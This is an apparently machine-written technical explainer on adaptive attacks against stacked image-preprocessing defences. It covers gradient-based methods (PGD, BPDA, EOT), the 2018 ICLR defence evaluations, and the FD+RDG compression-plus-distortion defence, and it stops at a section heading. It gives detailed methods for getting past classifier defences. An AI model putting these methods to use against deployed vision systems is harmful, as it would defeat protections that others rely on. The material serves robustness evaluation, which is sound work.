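# Adaptive attacks on stacked preprocessing defences: searching past non-differentiable stages, and how the cost grows with depth

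## Adversarial examples and preprocessing defences

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine learning system get it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows a picture of a king penguin that a standard image classifier labels correctly. The same network labels the picture a chihuahua after a pattern too faint for a person to notice is added. The problem is older than modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates early known instances to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. It credits two groups with independently working out how to construct such inputs by gradient optimisation in 2013.

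Preprocessing defences leave the classifier unchanged and clean up the image first, for example by compressing, resizing or smoothing it. Each such operation is a stage, and a composed defence runs two or more stages in sequence. Defenders stack stages in the hope that each extra one makes the attacker's job harder. Testing this requires an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence.

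The difference between the altered image and the original is the perturbation, usually written δ, so the attacker submits x + δ in place of x. Without a limit on δ, the task is trivial because the attacker could replace the penguin with a photograph of a real chihuahua. Evaluators therefore choose a distance measure and a maximum distance, ε. Under the most common measure for images, the ℓ∞ norm, no single pixel value may change by more than ε. For pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. In both cases, evaluators assume that a change this small does not alter what the picture shows. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that real attackers face no such limit, but they defend using one because a classifier that fails within it will almost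 certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen in advance, which is harder. Targeted attacks are also a more informative test on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. As Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much. For a defender, however, resisting untargeted attacks is the stronger claim. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images for which the attack has produced the target label. Some papers count any changed prediction as a success, and many report the classifier's remaining accuracy instead, so figures from different papers are seldom exactly comparable.

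### Following the gradient

Training a classifier f means choosing a loss L, a number that grows as the output f(x) departs from the correct label y, and adjusting the network's weights to bring it down. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to push the loss up. What makes this practical is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which lists for every pixel value how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write in essentially this form:

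xₜ₊₁ = Π [ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) ]

The sign function keeps only the direction in which each pixel should move, α is the step size, and Π clips the result to within ε of the original image. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε.

Such small changes are enough because there are so many of them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Changing one of them by 0.03 hardly affects the loss, but the attacker changes each in the direction that increases the loss, and to a first approximation the effects add up. The choice of starting point also matters little. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several small test images and found the final losses tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers.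 They took this as evidence that PGD does about as well as any method that relies on gradients alone.

### What a stage in front does to the gradient

Now put a preprocessing stage g in front of the classifier, so that the defended system computes f(g(x)). The attacker still controls only x, and the chain rule splits the gradient that PGD needs into two factors:

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x)

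The right-hand factor describes which changes to the *preprocessed* image z would raise the loss. Anyone who has the classifier can compute it. The other factor, J, is the matrix of derivatives of g, and it describes how z responds to changes in the original image x. Without J, the attacker knows how z should change but not how to change x to produce that effect.

Suppose g rounds every pixel value to one decimal place. Pixels at 0.429, 0.43 and 0.431 all become 0.4, so the derivative there is zero. Rounding is flat everywhere except at isolated jumps, such as the one at 0.45, where the output rises to 0.5 and the derivative does not exist. Away from these jumps, J is a matrix of zeros, so its product with the classifier's gradient is zero for any classifier, and PGD leaves the image unchanged. With several stages in sequence, J is the product of the stages' derivative matrices, so a single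 rounding step anywhere in the chain makes the whole gradient zero.

If the attacker raises that pixel by 0.03, from 0.43 to 0.46, the change is within the usual limit, but the rounded value goes from 0.4 to 0.5. The classifier therefore receives a change of 0.1, more than three times the attacker's. Rounding removes the gradient the attacker would follow to find an adversarial image, but such an image may well still exist.

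### Why defenders like preprocessing

The main alternative to preprocessing is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the network their correct labels. This takes a lot of computation, and NIST notes that it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. A preprocessing stage needs no retraining, adds little running time, and can go in front of any classifier, including one that somebody else built. Two papers from late 2017 strongly influenced later preprocessing defences.

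Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried five transformations on ImageNet:

- cropping and rescaling, with the predictions averaged over 30 random crops
- reducing each colour value to 3 bits, which is rounding much as above
- JPEG compression at quality 75
- total variance minimisation, which drops a random selection of pixels and rebuilds the simplest image consistent with those that remain
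- quilting, which reassembles the picture from 5 by 5 patches drawn from a database of a million patches of clean photographs

They wanted a stage to be non-differentiable, and preferably random, so that an attacker would struggle even with full knowledge of it. They dismissed median filtering as probably too weak because an attacker can differentiate through it.

With an unmodified network, averaging over random crops gave the right label for 40 to 60% of attacked images, where 76% was the most one could expect. Total variance minimisation and quilting managed 30 to 40%. A network retrained on quilted images withstood 80 to 90% of attacks prepared against an ordinary network, but this gives up the advantage of not retraining. Quilting also reduced accuracy on images that had not been attacked, severely without retraining and to about 70% with it. A larger reservation is that the attacker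 had the network's weights in some experiments but did not have the transformation in any of them.

Xie and colleagues relied on randomness alone. Their defence resizes a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position on a 331-pixel black square, which gives 12,528 possible arrangements. On images that the undefended networks all classified correctly, the defence lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. When the attacker ignored the random layers, it raised the accuracy of Inception-v3, a standard network, from 0% to 96.9% against the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong iterative method. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defence came second among 107 entries in a 2017 defence competition, where adversarial training alone ranked 56th.

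Unlike Guo and colleagues, they tested attackers who knew about the stage. When the attacker optimised against 21 fixed arrangements at once, accuracy fell from 96.9% to 62.9%. They ruled out the obvious next step, optimising against all 12,528, as "computationally impossible". The drop at 21 could have been taken as a sign that optimising against more arrangements would lower accuracy further.

### What the attacker knows

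The defences in both papers seemed strong partly because the attacker was limited. Evaluators have since become stricter about such limits, and they usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model, the defence and all their parameters. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle, published in 1883, which holds that a cryptographic system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A preprocessing algorithm makes a poor key because people copy and publish the software that contains it, and replacing it after a leak means designing a new defence.

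Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker who queries the system cannot extract it. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtraction. A white-box attacker facing the resizing defence therefore knows the range of sizes and positions but not which ones the system will draw next. A defence that withstands this attacker also withstands weaker ones, but the reverse is not always true.

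People still propose the same preprocessing stages for new systems, and recent results show how much their effectiveness depends on whether the attacker knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests them on a vision-language agent, a model that looks at a rendered shop page and picks a product. The attacker perturbs one product photo by up to 64/255, which is enough for the change to be visible. With JPEG compression at quality 60, the agent chose correctly on 40.0% of 60 attacked pages when the attacker did not know about the compression, but on only 8.3% when the attacker optimised through it. With a much heavier stage, which adds noise and removes it again with a diffusion model, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 57.5%. Lin, Guo and colleagues treat 57.5% as an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it.

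*GateDrain* (2026) has a similar result for small devices that forward an image to a cloud server when their own model's prediction is uncertain. The attack makes the device forward images needlessly. Several kinds of preprocessing seemed to help against an attacker who was unaware of them. Once the attacker accounted for the preprocessing, the device forwarded at least 99.8% of attacked images in all twelve settings tested.

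### Removing adversarial examples or hiding them

A defence can score well under attack because few harmful images exist within the perturbation limit, or because the attack failed to find them. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define the true adversarial risk as the average, over images, of the worst loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. An experiment measures only the average loss that one particular attack causes, which cannot exceed the true risk. They call the gap between the two the model's obscurity to that attack. A non-differentiable stage can widen this gap greatly without changing the true risk.

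To find out which had happened, they attacked several published defences with a search that estimates a direction from the outputs, without needing a derivative. With perturbations limited to 2/255 on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 15% to 0% for a defence of the kind Guo and colleagues proposed, and from 36% to under 1% for random resizing and padding. Athalye and colleagues reached 0% on both with gradient-based attacks. They used BPDA, which substitutes the derivative of a smooth approximation for that of the non-differentiable stage, and EOT, which averages the gradient over many random draws. The attack that Xie and colleagues had called impossible reached a 100% targeted success rate. Two different methods found many harmful images, which makes it unlikely that the stages had removed them. By contrast, Athalye and colleagues could not lower the 47% accuracy claimed for the adversarially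 trained network of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

Preprocessing defences need not fall into the second category. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman et al., 2020) puts a trained denoiser in front of an unmodified classifier and then applies randomised smoothing. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image, denoises and classifies each one, and returns the most common label. Two images that lie close together produce nearly the same spread of noisy copies, so a small perturbation cannot overturn a clear majority. The size of the majority gives an ℓ2 distance within which no attack can change the label. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using an off-the-shelf diffusion model as the denoiser. The guarantee covers only some test images, and NIST lists reduced accuracy among the drawbacks. However, JPEG, quilting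 and random resizing offer no comparable guarantee about which harmful images exist.

For stages without a proof, the defender can still argue that harmful images take a lot of work to find. Athalye and colleagues reject this argument. If an attack takes ten seconds on one defence and one second on another, they write, "the robustness *has not increased*". That seems right for a factor of ten, but it is less obviously right for every factor, since cryptography relies on attacks that are possible in principle but take too long in practice. People can rely on an encryption key because each added bit doubles the work of guessing it. To justify similar trust, a stack of preprocessing stages would have to increase the attacker's work in a similar way as stages are added, even after the attacker has recovered whatever gradient the stages leave.

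## Recovering a gradient stage by stage

How much gradient a stack leaves depends on its individual stages. An evaluator therefore starts by listing the stages in the order the image passes through them, then checks whether each one has a useful derivative and whether it uses random numbers. Athalye and colleagues sorted the five transformations of Guo and colleagues this way. With median filtering added, the list covers all four combinations of these two properties.

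| Stage | Useful derivative | Random | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median filtering | yes | no | uses the true derivative |
| Cropping and rescaling | yes | yes | averages over draws (EOT) |
| Colour reduction, JPEG | no | no | substitutes a stand-in (BPDA) |
| Total variance minimisation, quilting | no | yes | does both |

Athalye and colleagues say that a defence has obfuscated gradients when its design necessarily leaves gradient descent without a useful direction. They describe three types. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as after rounding. Stochastic gradients vary between runs because the defence is random. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from stages that run a long computation, where the product of many derivatives is too small or too large to use. For such a stage g, the attacker can sometimes search over the inputs z of a smooth function h whose outputs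 g does not change, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) and the attack does not need the derivative of g. Compression and random distortion cause only shattered and stochastic gradients, which BPDA and EOT address.

### A stand-in for the missing derivative

A preprocessing stage has to keep the picture recognisable, so g(x) usually lies close to x. If g(x) ≈ x, then its derivative should be roughly that of the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. The simplest form of BPDA therefore puts the identity matrix in place of J in the chain rule:

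∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x)

Each step of the attack then goes as follows:

1. Run the real stage to get z = g(x).
2. Run the classifier on z and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z.
3. Move x in that direction, as if the gradient were with respect to x, and clip the result to within ε of the original.

In *advertorch v0.1* (2019), a software library for such attacks, one line of code replaces the stage's derivative and leaves its forward computation unchanged.

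The idea comes from training networks with hard thresholds, where it is called the straight-through estimator. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) traces it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. According to the same paper, the estimate is biased, and although its sign is right for a single layer of neurons, it may be wrong through several. This is a reason to expect BPDA to become less reliable as a stack gets deeper.

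For example, suppose a single pixel at 0.43 passes through the stage from the previous section that rounds to one decimal place. The loss is L(z) = z², where z is the rounded value, so its derivative is 2z. The attacker wants to raise the loss, moves the pixel in steps of 0.008 and may change it by at most 0.031.

| Step | x | g(x) | Loss | True derivative | BPDA derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
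| 0 | 0.430 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 × 0.8 = 0 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.438 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.454 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 × 1.0 = 0 | 1 × 1.0 = 1.0 |

The first two BPDA steps leave the loss unchanged, but the third moves the pixel past the jump at 0.45 and the loss rises. Wasted steps like these are one reason BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with correct gradients.

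Some pixels can't move far enough to round to a different value. One that starts at 0.41 can reach only 0.441, which still rounds to 0.4. If pixel values are spread evenly, about 31% of them lie within 0.031 of the next jump up, and each of those changes by 0.1 after rounding. The average change is 0.31 × 0.1 = 0.031, the same as without rounding. A derivative of 1 is therefore wrong for each pixel but right on average over the many pixels in an image.

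The stand-in belongs only in the backward pass. Suppose the classifier changes its label once z exceeds 0.44. An attacker who used the identity in both passes would see a success at x = 0.446 and stop, but the real classifier would still receive 0.4 and keep its original label. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both passes, the attack failed completely on one defence and was many times less effective on another.

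The general form of BPDA works for any layer fⁱ in the system, using any differentiable function s such that s(a) ≈ fⁱ(a). The forward pass computes fⁱ(a), and the backward pass multiplies by the derivative of s. Thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, needs this form because its output has more numbers than its input, so the identity can't approximate it. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced each digit's jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp that starts rising at the same threshold. An attacker can also write a smooth formula for a stage or train a network to imitate it.

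### When the identity misleads

Rounding and JPEG change pixel values but leave the pixels in place. The identity does much worse with a stage that moves pixels. Suppose a stage shifts a row of pixels one place to the right, so that the second output is the first input. The gradient for the second output then belongs to the first input, but the identity assigns it to the second. If the signs of the gradient alternate along the row, the attacker pushes every pixel the wrong way and makes the image less adversarial.

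Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, ran targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images behind a random resizing and padding stage. After 50 rounds of BPDA with the identity, the success rate was still around zero. With EOT added, it reached 100% within 50 rounds, so the earlier failure was weak evidence that the defence was robust.

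Stages that move pixels rarely need a differentiable stand-in. Once the attacker has fixed the random numbers, a crop, shift or stretch makes each output pixel a weighted sum of input pixels, so the stage has the form t(x) = Ax + b and its derivative is A. Multiplying by Aᵀ in the backward pass sends the gradient at each output pixel back to the input pixels that contributed to it. The attacker still does not know which A the system will draw.

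### Averaging over random draws

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) originally developed EOT, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, to make objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. They optimised an object's surface pattern across random camera distances, rotations and lighting, and 3D-printed a turtle that a standard ImageNet classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. The same method works against a defence that distorts its input at random, because the attacker only needs an image that gets the wrong label under most of the random distortions.

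The attacker therefore raises the *expected* loss over the transformations t that the defence might apply. For differentiable transformations, the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, and a sample of n draws approximates it:

∇ₓ E_t[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E_t[∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

Averaging helps because it keeps the part of the gradient that all draws share, while the parts specific to each draw tend to cancel. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. A single draw has the right sign 69% of the time. The mean of 30 draws has a standard deviation of 2/√30, or about 0.37, so it has the right sign 99.7% of the time.

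Each of the 30 draws needs its own forward and backward pass, so a step takes about 30 times the gradient computation, though the attacker can run the draws in parallel. *Stochastic Security* (2020) gives 10 to 30 samples as the usual range. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, measure the computation an attack needs as steps times samples, so the EOT attacks on the defences of Guo and Xie used 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 gradients for each image. When stages take a lot of computation, evaluators use fewer samples or steps. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes an attack on a diffusion model that cleans up recordings, in which every sample requires a run of the whole pipeline. The evaluators used 8 samples and 20 steps, or 160 runs.

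Much of that work may be unnecessary when a defence is only mildly random. Gao and colleagues reran the attacks with a single draw per step, and 200 steps achieved a 100% success rate against random resizing. Against the transformations of Guo and colleagues, 1,000 smaller steps reached 99.0%. Each PGD step uses a fresh draw, so a long run of small steps already does some averaging. Explicit averaging helps when the randomness is heavier. Against strong Gaussian noise, 100 steps with 10 samples each reached a targeted success rate of 40.3%, while the same total number of samples spread over 1,000 steps reached 34.8%.

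The number of samples an attack needs is hard to predict. In *DRIFT* (2025), going from 5 to 20 samples lowered a randomised defence's accuracy by 5.8 percentage points at ε = 1/255 and by about 19 points at 8/255. At the larger limit, 6.3 of those points came from going from 10 to 20 samples, so the attack had probably not reached its full strength. It is therefore sensible to keep adding samples until accuracy stops falling.

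Even then, the optimiser may limit the attack. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, attacked a carefully tuned stack of random, differentiable transformations on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their attack reduced accuracy to 6.3%, compared with 70.8% under standard EOT. It averaged the classifier's raw scores before computing the loss, relied more on the gradient through the network's shortcut connections, and used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. All three changes contributed, and accuracy levelled off only after more than a thousand iterations.

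### Combining the two

EOT alone can't recover a gradient through a stage like rounding, since the average of 30 zeros is zero. Suppose a stage adds uniform random noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to a pixel value x and then rounds the result to one decimal place. Averaged over the noise, the output is exactly x, which has a derivative of 1, yet the derivative of each draw is 0. The gradient of the average differs from the average of the gradients because rounding makes the output jump. BPDA with the identity uses a derivative of 1, which is exactly right in this case.

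Now take a pipeline in which a non-differentiable stage q, such as compression, comes before a random but differentiable stage t. The attacker computes

(1/n) Σᵢ Sᵀ · J_tᵢ(q(x))ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = tᵢ(q(x))

where J_tᵢ is the true derivative of the i-th draw of t, and S is the derivative of the stand-in for q. Because q is deterministic and comes first, the attacker runs it once per step. The attacker then draws n versions of t, runs the classifier on each result, and carries each gradient back through the classifier and t with the true derivatives. Only q gets a stand-in. If that is the identity, S drops out and the average goes straight into the PGD step. If the random stage came first, q would have to run once for every draw.

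*LogiC-Diff* (2026), on AI-enabled machinery and other physical systems, follows this approach. The attack substitutes the identity only for a projection step that has no derivative, and its variant for random defences averages over 20 random draws per update.

The best evidence for keeping true derivatives wherever they exist comes from Sitawarin and colleagues. They re-implemented BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms), a defence that applies randomly chosen image transformations in random order, and attacked it using different substitutes for the derivative. BaRT's accuracy was about 88% without an attack, and lower accuracy under attack means the attack is stronger.

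| Transformations in the defence | Trained stand-ins for most stages | Identity for every stage | True derivatives where they exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26, of which 21 differentiable | 52.3% | 36.5% | 25.2% |
| The 21 differentiable ones | 65.3% | 41.3% | 26.1% |

When the attacker approximated a derivative that was already available, the defence appeared up to two and a half times as accurate. The chain rule multiplies the stages' derivatives together, so one bad approximation can make the whole gradient wrong. The trained networks were worse approximations than the identity function, partly because their design could not move a pixel more than 11 places, and a crop moves pixels much further.

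ME-Net, a defence that drops pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest, is a partial exception. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) first approximated the derivative of all the preprocessing with the identity, which left 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Averaging over 40 random draws reduced this to 15%. They expected a further gain from using the true derivative of the pixel-dropping and approximating only the reconstruction, but the attack was slightly less effective. There may have been little left to gain, because the classifier had been trained on images with missing pixels and they could not get its accuracy below 10% even without preprocessing.

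Sometimes a derivative exists but takes too much memory to compute, as with long diffusion processes, so evaluators use the identity's derivative instead. This probably makes the defence look stronger than it is. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026), BPDA with 20-sample EOT failed to attack diffusion-based defences effectively, and exact gradients were clearly stronger. The audio evaluation with 8 samples used the identity for the same kind of stage, so its error rates under attack are probably too low.

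### Nine defences from one conference

The case for BPDA and EOT rests largely on the 2018 study by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. They examined the nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed to withstand a white-box attacker without offering a proof. They attacked each defence using the data and perturbation limit from its original paper. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients.

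| Defence | What it does | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns pixel values into rows of ones and zeros | BPDA with ramps | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | flags inputs by their distance to clean examples | confident adversarial examples, made without regard to the detector | 5% |
| Input transformations (Guo) | compresses or rebuilds the image | BPDA, EOT or both | 0% |
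| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off neurons at random | EOT with 10 samples | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie) | rescales and moves the image | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | replaces the image with a more probable one nearby | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the image with the nearest one a generative model can produce | BPDA | 55% |

They counted the first six as completely circumvented and Defense-GAN, tested on handwritten digits, as partly circumvented. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up. In *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017, revised 2019), Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues cut Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3% by combining EOT with a search over the generative model's inputs instead of over pixels.

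The original evaluation of thermometer encoding greatly overstated its robustness, even though it included an adaptive attack. That attack left 50% accuracy, while BPDA reduced accuracy to 0%. The evaluation also reported 80% accuracy when the encoding was combined with adversarial training, but BPDA reduced this to 30%. That is well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding, presumably because the network was trained on attacks that were too weak.

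In the original results, adversarial examples made on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which had far more information, lowered it only to 80%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list this among several signs that an attack is following a bad gradient. Others are that a single large step works better than many small ones, random sampling finds adversarial images where the gradient attack finds none, and the attack still fails on some images when the perturbation is unlimited. An evaluator who has assembled a gradient from true derivatives, averages and stand-ins can check it for the same signs.

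Qiu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that BPDA and EOT "seem to have ended the arms race". As they describe the attacks, BPDA needs g(x) ≈ x and EOT needs a derivative for every random draw. They therefore put a non-differentiable compression stage in front of one that moves pixels at random, the combination FD+RDG. However, BPDA needs g(x) ≈ x only when it uses the identity function in place of the stage. In general, it needs only some differentiable function that resembles the stage, and the random stage may need no stand-in at all.

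## A two-stage defence designed to resist both methods

Qiu and colleagues first described FD+RDG in May 2020. That December, *FENCEBOX* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) presented a library of 15 preprocessing stages and used FD+RDG to show how to combine two of them. A journal version, *An Efficient Preprocessing-Based Approach to Mitigate Advanced Adversarial Attacks* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues), went online in 2021. It kept the two-step design but changed the compression settings.

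### Four requirements

The May paper asks four things of a preprocessing function g:

- Ordinary images must keep their labels. This stops no attack, but nobody would use a defence without it.
- The output must lie far from the input. This is meant to stop BPDA with the identity.
- The output must be random. A gradient from one run is then a poor guide to the next, and no fixed function can imitate g closely.
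- The function must be non-differentiable. This is meant to stop standard gradient attacks such as PGD, and EOT as well.

A single stage seldom meets all four requirements, so Qiu and colleagues combine two stages. The journal version merges distance from the input and randomness into one requirement called non-approximation, which means that it should be hard to find a differentiable function whose gradient resembles that of g. This requirement conflicts with keeping accuracy, since a more random stage also does more damage to ordinary images.

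### Feature Distillation

FD is a modified form of JPEG compression by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Distillation*. It has four steps:

1. Cut the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
2. Apply the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a block's 64 pixel values as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, from uniform brightness to fine checks.
3. Divide each coefficient by its entry in a quantisation table, round the result to a whole number, and multiply it by the same entry again.
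4. Apply the inverse transform to get pixels back.

If the table entry (the quantisation step) is 30, a coefficient of 70 becomes 60 and one of 76 becomes 90. The transform and its inverse are linear, so only the rounding in step 3 lacks a useful derivative.

Ordinary JPEG rounds fine patterns most coarsely because people hardly notice their loss. Liu and colleagues found that much of an adversarial perturbation survives this rounding, because it is spread almost randomly over all 64 frequencies, and that JPEG discards some fine detail that networks use. At JPEG quality 50, a simple gradient attack still succeeded 62% of the time against MobileNet, a small classifier, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 8 percentage points. FD measures how much each coefficient varies across ordinary images and treats the most variable ones as the most informative. It rounds the top 15 in steps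 of 20 and the other 49 in steps of 30, which lowers accuracy by at most about one percentage point. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that a defender has to find settings like these by experiment.

The size of the quantisation step depends on ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel. A change within that limit moves each coefficient by at most 8ε. If a coefficient starts exactly on a multiple of the step, rounding removes the change completely as long as half the step exceeds 8ε, so the step must be larger than 16ε. For pixel values from 0 to 255, a step of 30 is enough for an ε of about 0.007 on the 0-to-1 scale. An ε of 0.05 would need a step of about 205, which would destroy most of the picture.

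The starting condition also holds only for images compressed with the same table before the attacker changed them. In other images, some coefficients start close to a rounding boundary, and a small change moves them by a whole step. A white-box attacker can exploit this. When Liu and colleagues ran BPDA for 100 iterations on Inception V3 behind FD, only 10% of the attacked images kept their correct label. Doubling the rounding steps raised this to 42% and tripling them to 60%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 77% to 76% and 74%, respectively. They call these coarser single-pass variants FD(2x) and FD(3x), whereas Qiu and colleagues use FD×2 and FD×3 for two or three passes in a row.

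### Random Distortion over Grids

Qiu and colleagues designed RDG themselves. It stretches some parts of the picture and squeezes others:

1. Pick one of the four corners at random as the starting point.
2. Lay a grid over the image from that corner. Regular grid lines would be d pixels apart, but RDG spaces each one d(1 + u) pixels from the last, where u is a fresh random number between −δ and δ.
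3. Resize every uneven cell to a regular d by d square and join the squares together.
4. Crop or pad the result to the original size.

With d at 20 and δ at 0.15, the cells are between 17 and 23 pixels wide. RDG squeezes a 23-pixel cell into 20 pixels, which removes three columns, and stretches a 17-pixel cell to fit. These shifts accumulate across cells. After 14 cells, near the far side of a 299-pixel image, the standard deviation of the shift is about 6.5 pixels, so the identity function would typically assign a gradient there to a pixel several places away from the right one. Stretching also pushes part of the picture off the edge. With δ at 0.15, Qiu and colleagues report that each run drops 20 to 30% of the pixels and moves more than 90% of them. Raising δ to 0.30 lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95% to 91%.

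The system applies FD, then RDG, then the classifier, computing f(RDG(FD(x))). To measure the randomness of the journal version, Qiu and colleagues passed the same image through it repeatedly and compared pairs of outputs. The typical difference was 0.22 per pixel value, where values range from 0 to 1. The random resizing defence of Xie and colleagues scored 0.21, and EOT defeats it completely. This much randomness therefore does not protect against EOT, so the argument that the two-stage defence resists EOT depends on the compression stage.

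### How they tested it

All three papers use Inception V3 and 100 randomly selected ImageNet images that the model labels correctly without a defence. Each attack is targeted, with a randomly chosen target label. EOT averages over 30 draws per step. Qiu and colleagues tried between 2 and 40 draws and found the number made little difference to the success rate. An attack ends when the image gets the target label or the perturbation reaches an ℓ2 limit of 0.05.

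That limit follows a convention that Athalye and colleagues also use, and it differs from the ordinary Euclidean length. It is the root-mean-square change per pixel value:

√( (1/N) Σᵢ δᵢ² ), where N = 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203

The Euclidean length is larger by a factor of √N, or about 518, so the limit corresponds to a length of about 26. A measurement in the journal version confirms this reading. It lists an ℓ2 size of 0.0099 for the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.01, which changes nearly every pixel value by exactly 0.01.

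An attacker could reach the limit by changing every value by 0.05, about 13 of the 255 brightness levels, or by changing one value in a hundred by 0.5. Any perturbation within the common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 also falls within this one, since its root-mean-square size cannot exceed 0.031. Perturbations well below the limit can fool the undefended classifier. The Carlini-Wagner attack reached 100% success on it with an average size of 0.016, and an older optimisation method did so with 0.0013.

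### Each stage alone and both together

The results in FenceBox fit the reasoning behind the design. The table gives the share of attacked images that kept their correct label and the share that got the attacker's target label.

| Defence | Attack | Correct label | Target label (ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDG | BPDA, up to the limit | 52% | 1% |
| RDG | EOT | 9% | 82% |
| FD | BPDA, up to the limit | 39% | 27% |
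| FD+RDG | BPDA, up to the limit | 62% | 2% |
| FD+RDG | BPDA and EOT, 50 rounds | 60% | 6% |
| FD+RDG | BPDA and EOT, up to the limit | 58% | about 7% |

BPDA with the identity almost always fails against RDG, but EOT succeeds on 82% of images. Against FD, BPDA succeeds on 27%. With both stages in place, the combined attack succeeds on about 7%, and the May paper reports 95% accuracy on unattacked images. The attack was tested on only 100 images, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%, but the gap between 7% and the rates for the separate stages is too wide to be due to chance.

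FenceBox also compares FD and RDG with the alternatives. BPDA reached at most 4% against any of the library's five distortion stages and between 27% and 100% against its five compression stages, with FD the lowest. The low rates for distortion are weaker evidence than they look, because one of those stages is a variant of random resizing and padding, where BPDA's failure means little.

The defence does less well when measured by correct labels. Under the combined attack, 58% of images kept the right label, about 7% got the target label, and some 35% got another wrong label. The classifier was therefore wrong on 42% of attacked images, compared with 5% of ordinary ones. Qiu and colleagues test only targeted attacks and say that a defender can mitigate untargeted ones in a similar way. Their figures make that doubtful, because an attack aimed at one particular label left 42% of images with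 a wrong label, and an attack that accepted any wrong label would presumably do at least as well.

The journal version replaces FD's quantisation table. Qiu and colleagues generated adversarial examples with the Carlini-Wagner attack, counted how often each coefficient changed most in a block, and converted the counts into quantisation steps between 20 and 100. The lowest frequencies had the highest counts, so they get the coarsest rounding. FD does roughly the reverse, rounding low frequencies more finely because they also vary most across ordinary photographs. After 50 rounds of BPDA, 72% of images still had the correct label with the new table, compared with 64% for FD with the same distortion stage. The attack's success rates were 1% and 2% respectively, a difference of one image. Against BPDA and EOT together, the journal version again reports 58% accuracy and a 7% success rate at the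 limit.

### A trained stand-in for the whole function

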